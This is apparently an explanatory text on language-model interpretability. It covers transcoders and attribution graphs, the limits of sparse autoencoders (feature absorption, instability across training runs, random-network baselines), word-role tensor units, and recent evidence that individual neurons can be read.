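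A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the method. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like a sparse autoencoder's, but it reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output. Its loss is therefore

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output. Researchers can then replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's latents. Each latent has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the stream, so researchers can calculate how strongly one latent feeds another.

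Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model in this way, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts.

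Transcoders' predictions of MLP outputs are too inaccurate for tracing a particular answer, so a corrected model adds error terms to them. If an MLP layer's real output is (2, 5) and the transcoder predicts (1.8, 4.5), the error term is (0.2, 0.5). The corrected model also uses the original model's attention patterns, held fixed. It gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

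The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active latents, error terms and possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by its connection to the later one, so a latent with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3. They remove the weaker nodes and group latents with similar roles by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for saying a capital to activate latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

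The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the latents for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the new answer.

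Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a graph cannot trace the causes of an output back past them. The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million latents, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In one case, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

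The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns form. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to the earlier mention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

A transcoder can also predict the right outputs through steps that differ from the model's. On one prompt, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven steps, all involving latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version reduced them to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may leave out steps in the model's computation. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* found that, in a toy model whose workings were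 known, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. Some researchers still use single-layer transcoders, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

### What researchers choose and what the data decide

Researchers who use these methods fix much of the level of description before training starts.

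| Choice | What it means for the description |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Each latent adds some amount of one fixed direction, so the method has to split a circular arrangement of states among several latents |
| Sparsity | A description with fewer or weaker active latents counts as better |
| Location | The latents describe one layer, the step through one MLP layer, or several layers together |
| Dictionary size | The number of latents limits how many distinctions the description can make |

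Training then finds the directions, the inputs that activate each latent, and how many latents are active on a given input. It can also show that a neuron is a good unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

The sparsity penalty can influence what counts as one feature. Suppose a network represents the word "the" in a physics text by adding two perpendicular directions, one for "the" and one for physics, each with strength 1. The penalty would be 2λ with two separate latents, but only about 1.41λ with a single latent for "the in physics". Bricken and colleagues found many such combined latents in the 2023 study, including hundreds for "the" in different contexts. They think the penalty may be partly responsible, but the network may also really use such combinations, because they allow sharper predictions about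 the next word.

The choice of what to reconstruct also affects which differences between activations are preserved. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations themselves, so its loss penalizes losing even differences that the network doesn't use, such as the one between (3, 4) and (4, 2) in the earlier two-neuron example. A transcoder trained to predict the next layer's output would not be penalized for losing that difference.

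Researchers often adjust the level of description again after training. On a prompt asking for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three latents that responded to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. They treated the three as one unit because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

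## Do learned features form one correct list of units?

Treating three latents for "digital" as one unit is harmless if a dictionary is just a tool for answering a particular question. But many researchers hoped that a network had its own list of features and that a sparse autoencoder could recover it, so nobody would need to choose a level of description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, connect this hope with plans to verify that a model will never lie, which would require a complete list of features.

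Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They devised tests for completeness and atomicity, and sparse autoencoders did badly on both.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only divides the same information more finely. They used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call "stitching", and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A latent that lowers the error carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The error rises when the smaller dictionary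 already had that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. For two directions of length 1, this is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For GPT-2, a latent with direction $d_i$ counted as new if

$$\max_j\,(d_i \cdot d'_j) < 0.7,$$

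where the $d'_j$ are the directions in the smaller dictionary.

In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these new latents to the smaller autoencoder cut its error by almost 10 per cent. New latents also reduced error, on average, at each later doubling the researchers tested, up to 12,288. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, though this doesn't prove that a large enough dictionary would also be incomplete.

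Other latents in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of latents in the smaller ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a simple example from the language model Gemma 2, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since one latent or two might be more useful depending on the question.

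### Blue squares and Albert Einstein

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions, and encodes a blue square by adding the directions for "blue" and "square", each with strength 1. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

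| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "Blue" and "square" | "Blue square" |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | None | None |
| Latents to ablate to remove blue everywhere | One | Three |

The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations for the same reason that it favours a single latent for "the in physics". An autoencoder with only six latents can't learn all nine, so it is more likely to find the colours and shapes. In this example, a larger dictionary hides the parts that the network used to build its representation.

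To see whether real latents were compounds like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words starting with a capital E. "Rugby" split into parts that included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

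Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones.

This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also does not show whether the network uses the parts separately. If a later layer responds to blue things of any shape, "blue" is a useful unit, but if it responds only to blue squares, "blue square" may describe the computation better.

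### A latent that misses the word "short"

Splitting and joining change how finely a dictionary divides things. Chanin and colleagues identified feature absorption, which makes individual latents misleading. It occurs when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short".

Suppose a network encodes "short" as $p + c$, where $p$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ is a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word. An autoencoder could use one latent for $p$ and another for $c$, with a total activation of 2. It could instead use a single latent along $p + c$, with an activation of 1.41, and keep the "starts with S" latent off for this word. The encoder can do this by computing the "starts with S" latent as a dot product with $p - c$, which gives 1 for other words starting with S and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Both options reconstruct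 the word perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favors the second, even though the "starts with S" latent then misses a word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

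They then found a real case in Gemma 2. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as the main latent's direction was. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When they first removed the S component from the "short" latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter S that the "starts with S" latent did not reflect.

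Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders tested, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measurements all concern spelling, so the rate could differ for other subjects. Still, a researcher who finds a "deception" latent inactive can't conclude that the model represents no deception.

### Different starting points, different latents

A canonical list also has to be unique. An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. A method that recovered the network's own features should produce the same latents for any seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a latent in the other autoencoder.

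| Researchers | Model | Latents | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Several sizes | 94% had a close match |

Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, whereas Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty and compared only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that a sparsity penalty gave more stable results. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

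Any single training run misses some interpretable latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one run had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Many of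 the unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation.

After longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable. A sparsity penalty almost eliminated unstable latents, but the autoencoder explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar level of sparsity.

The unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, because each run learned different axes for the plane. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent, but where it does, the subspace is a better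 unit than any direction in it.

However, a latent can be stable across runs and still be incorrect, because the sparsity penalty pushes every run towards compounds like "blue square".

### Autoencoders for random networks

Latents can also have convincing labels when there is little to explain. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in a one-layer network with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised each model's weights, trained autoencoders on its activations and scored automated descriptions of the latents. The scores were often similar to those for trained models, particularly for the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random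 noise.

As in the shuffled network, latents from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but not in random ones, which is consistent with trained models having more abstract features in those layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, very few latents reappeared consistently, although many still had high-scoring descriptions.

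In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In some versions, they fixed either the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each decoder direction move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The table compares these versions with ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2.

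| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that the usual tests are too weak to establish that an autoencoder has found a network's features. They don't show that trained latents are meaningless, because the partly random autoencoders still learned something. An encoder can learn when each latent should be active even if the decoder is fixed, and a direction that turns by 37 degrees can gain a learned component of 0.6.

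Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. They combined 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, in 100 dimensions. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43 per cent. All four mainly found the most common features.

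### Are the latents useful anyway?

A dictionary could be useful without being canonical. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on latents and compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activations directly. If they correspond to meaningful concepts, the latents should help most when data are scarce or unreliable.

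Adding latent probes to a researcher's set of methods, and choosing the best method for each task on validation data, slightly reduced performance under normal conditions. It gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, latent probes also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on its French translation.

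There is less evidence on changing a model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which holding latents at fixed values was less effective than simpler methods at making a model unlearn dangerous biological knowledge. They also cite favourable cases, including one where researchers used latents to remove bias from a classifier.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user requests that differed from the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

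These comparisons are strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect a concept that researchers can already label, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the network's own features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage, because logistic regression can find a useful direction from labelled examples.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues partly supports this. A latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the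 labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression could reveal the same problem, but they had first noticed it through the latent.

### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

Better designs might remove some of these faults. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the probing study, says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious autoencoders, as long as nobody confuses their promise with the performance of current ones.

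Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders, are one such design. Their latents form groups of increasing size, each containing the one before, and each group has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not, the "starts with S" latent has to be active on the word "short", because no other latent in that group can represent the first letter. This should discourage absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes a related approach by learning a hierarchy of latents.

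The results so far are mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues tested an autoencoder that must reconstruct well both from its few most active latents and from a larger number. Only 3 per cent of its latents were unstable, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but it explained slightly less of the variance. Matryoshka autoencoders were among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement in probing that was not statistically significant.

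Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well.

### Days of the week on a circle

All these designs assume that a unit should be a single latent's direction. That assumption fails if a network represents something with a shape that needs several dimensions. Leask and colleagues cite a study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the activations for weekday names form a circle when reconstructed from a cluster of GPT-2 latents.

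Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Wednesday is then at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97). Moving from Monday to Wednesday means adding (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Thursday to Saturday means adding (0.68, −1.41). A rotation of about 103 degrees moves any day forward by two days, but no single direction does this for every day.

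A dictionary can describe this circle with seven latents, one for each day, or with fewer latents spaced around it and active in different proportions. Several such dictionaries can reconstruct all seven points, but researchers can see the cycle only by looking at the latents together, because no single latent represents it. Seeing the circle doesn't establish that the model uses it by rotating it. Testing that would take an intervention, and the earlier claim that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary addition is a reason to be cautious about assuming rotation.

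A circle is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that may bend through many dimensions. If a model placed years along a curve, one dictionary might divide the curve into decades and another into centuries. Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that concepts with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries, so we should expect different seeds to give different latents.

### A word multiplied by its role

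McCoy and colleagues' work from August 2026 is evidence for another kind of unit, the product of a word vector and a role vector. Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying a word's vector by each number in its role vector gives (2, 1, 0, 0) for "cats" as subject and (0, 0, 1, 3) for "dogs" as object. Adding these gives (2, 1, 1, 3) for "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb. The same steps give (1, 3, 2, 1) for "dogs chase cats".

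"Cats" as object is (0, 0, 2, 1), perpendicular to "cats" as subject. A dictionary could give each of these its own latent, but the list of directions wouldn't show that both involve cats. The dictionary would also need a latent for every word-role pair. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, that is 10,000 latents, compared with 1,010 word and role vectors.

McCoy and colleagues tested this structure on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They chose a set of roles for each task and fitted an approximation of the form

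$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a word or symbol, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, $\otimes$ is the multiplication in the example, and $W$ and $b$ adjust the result to fit the model's activations. When they replaced the model's own activations for the task input with these approximations, its accuracy on each task stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

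They then edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the product for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent.

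These edits would also work if the model stored every pair of word and role as a separate unit, so McCoy and colleagues refitted the approximation without certain pairs and tested it on those. If pairs were unrelated, the approximation could do no better on $n$ unseen pairs than to assign the leftover words to the leftover roles at random, which succeeds with probability $1/n!$, or one in six for three pairs. When there were several unseen pairs, it did substantially better than this in every task except arithmetic. It could do so only if the model combined words and roles systematically.

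This is better evidence for a unit than a readable label, because it includes both interventions and predictions about new combinations. But the researchers supplied the roles themselves, and the method can't distinguish this kind of multiplication from several similar operations. The evidence shows that some effective units have this structure, but doesn't give a complete list of them.

### Keep looking, choose by task, or do without

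Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest that people who want them try other methods. The work on subspaces and roles makes that suggestion reasonable. Most of the failures in this section come from trying to decompose activations into sparse sums of single directions, and a network might have a definite set of units that don't take that form. But a new method would have its own assumptions, so its units would have to pass tests that don't share them, such as predicting the effects of interventions on inputs that weren't used to find the units.

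Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes with current autoencoders and choosing the one that suits the task. Their probing results support this, since the best size varied between datasets. This is the most defensible way to use a dictionary now, provided that researchers decide what counts as success before they compare sizes. Otherwise they can choose whichever dictionary supports the interpretation they expected.

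Some tasks don't need a decomposition. For detecting a known concept from labelled examples, a linear probe is the better first choice because it takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate. A dictionary is more useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for, but the latents it suggests are hypotheses to test. Neither method can guarantee that a model represents nothing else.

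## Can single neurons be read after all?

Training a dictionary takes computing time and introduces reconstruction errors, so it is worth doing only if latents are better units than the neurons a network already has. For several years, most interpretability researchers assumed they were. In 2026, three groups re-examined the neurons of large language models and found them much more useful than earlier results had suggested.

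### A circuit of two hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with latents on subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". In a harder version, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. The researchers measured $m$, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

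They wanted a small set of units that could do the task. To test a candidate circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured $m$ again. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. This gives two scores:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

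Here $m(M)$ is the average result for the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ the result with only the circuit intact, and $m(\bar{C})$ the result with only the rest intact. If these are 4, 0, 3.6 and 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. A faithful circuit can still have a high completeness score if other units duplicate its function, because the model then picks the right verb without the circuit.

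With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect, and circuits made of latents were no smaller. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. The researchers counted one neuron at two token positions as two units.

Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had measured the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. The output comes after the down projection, the matrix $W_2$ that maps the neurons back to the width of the residual stream. Suppose one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and its column of $W_2$ is (0.6, 0.8). The layer's output is then (1.2, 1.6), so one active neuron produces two nonzero coordinates, and in a real model it produces thousands. Unlike the output coordinates, the neurons form a privileged basis. Measuring before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

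The remaining gap came from the way researchers find the important units. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so they estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, which gives the change in $m$ for a tiny change in the neuron. A common method, integrated gradients, moves the neuron's activation in steps from its value for "The parent" to its value for "The parents", averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change. The estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient, taken in a simplified copy of the model:

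$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\mathrm{copy}}}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. The copy replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Llama uses a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. If $x$ is 2, the factor is 0.88, and the copy holds it there.

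Llama's neurons also multiply two numbers together. For a stream vector $h$, a neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h),$$

where $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors and the first factor acts as a gate. If the gate is 3 and the other factor is 4, the activation is 12, and an ordinary gradient credits each factor with the full 12. RelP halves both amounts, so that the credit adds up to 12 instead of 24. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

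Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without matched pairs of sentences. In a second study, the team looked at questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which other researchers had traced with transcoders. Small sets of neurons mapped a city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

However, a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Two hundred neurons could determine the verb even if each also responded to ten unrelated things in other sentences.

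### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in networks being readable, makes the boldest claims about what neurons mean. In October 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of them.

According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. A Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, adds that foxes' pointed faces and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation. On this view, the whiskers in the old synthetic images came from the method, because a search for the image that most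 activates the neuron drifts towards the many cats and dogs in the training set.

Cammarata also rejects the original interpretation of the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. In this account, those neurons detect whether an object faces the camera symmetrically, as both cars and dogs can. Superposition would require a later layer to read "car" back out of them, and Cammarata reports that none does.

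The new readings cover inputs, such as fireboats, that no one would have thought to try from the reading "cats and cars". But two cases are too few to show how common polysemantic neurons are. The broader evidence comes from retraining. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

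In another experiment, described by 高, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead, they responded to broader features, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because the toy models predicted superposition for features that are rarely active, and most photographs contain curves.

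Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect additional things, each related to something it already detects. One language-model neuron started by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and each can have its own job. For example, if the gate is 3 and the other factor is −2, the activation is −6, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it.

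Some researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

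### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire's technical evidence is in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

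They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier units that drove the neuron and the later units that used its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing an ablated neuron's strong activations with these estimates repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

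The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these results. Random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to, so a vague description such as "American places" might distinguish passages about Colorado from other text almost as well as an exact description would. Latents from random networks have also scored well on automated tests of this kind. Estimating activations is harder, because the estimates have to restore the model's own predictions. The tests on newly written text show that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they were based on. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

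The ablation result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Within each family of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, though the number of neurons needed rose.

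| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire had also left out a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai included it and found that Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

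The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons receive only a narrow range of inputs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

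These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits. A few hundred neurons can determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are", while predicting ordinary text almost as well as the full model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token. Tracing one behaviour through neurons therefore looks practical, but accounting for everything a large model does on a single token would be a huge job even with a perfect label for every neuron.

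### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron concern what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They started from the fact that a neuron's contribution is always its activation times one fixed vector $w$, its column of the down projection.

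A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

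To translate $w$ into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final layer. A matrix called the Jacobian gives this effect for a particular text, and the lens uses the average, $\bar{J}_\ell$, over many token positions. The model's unembedding matrix $U$ then turns the result into a score for each token:

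$$\text{scores} = U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,w.$$

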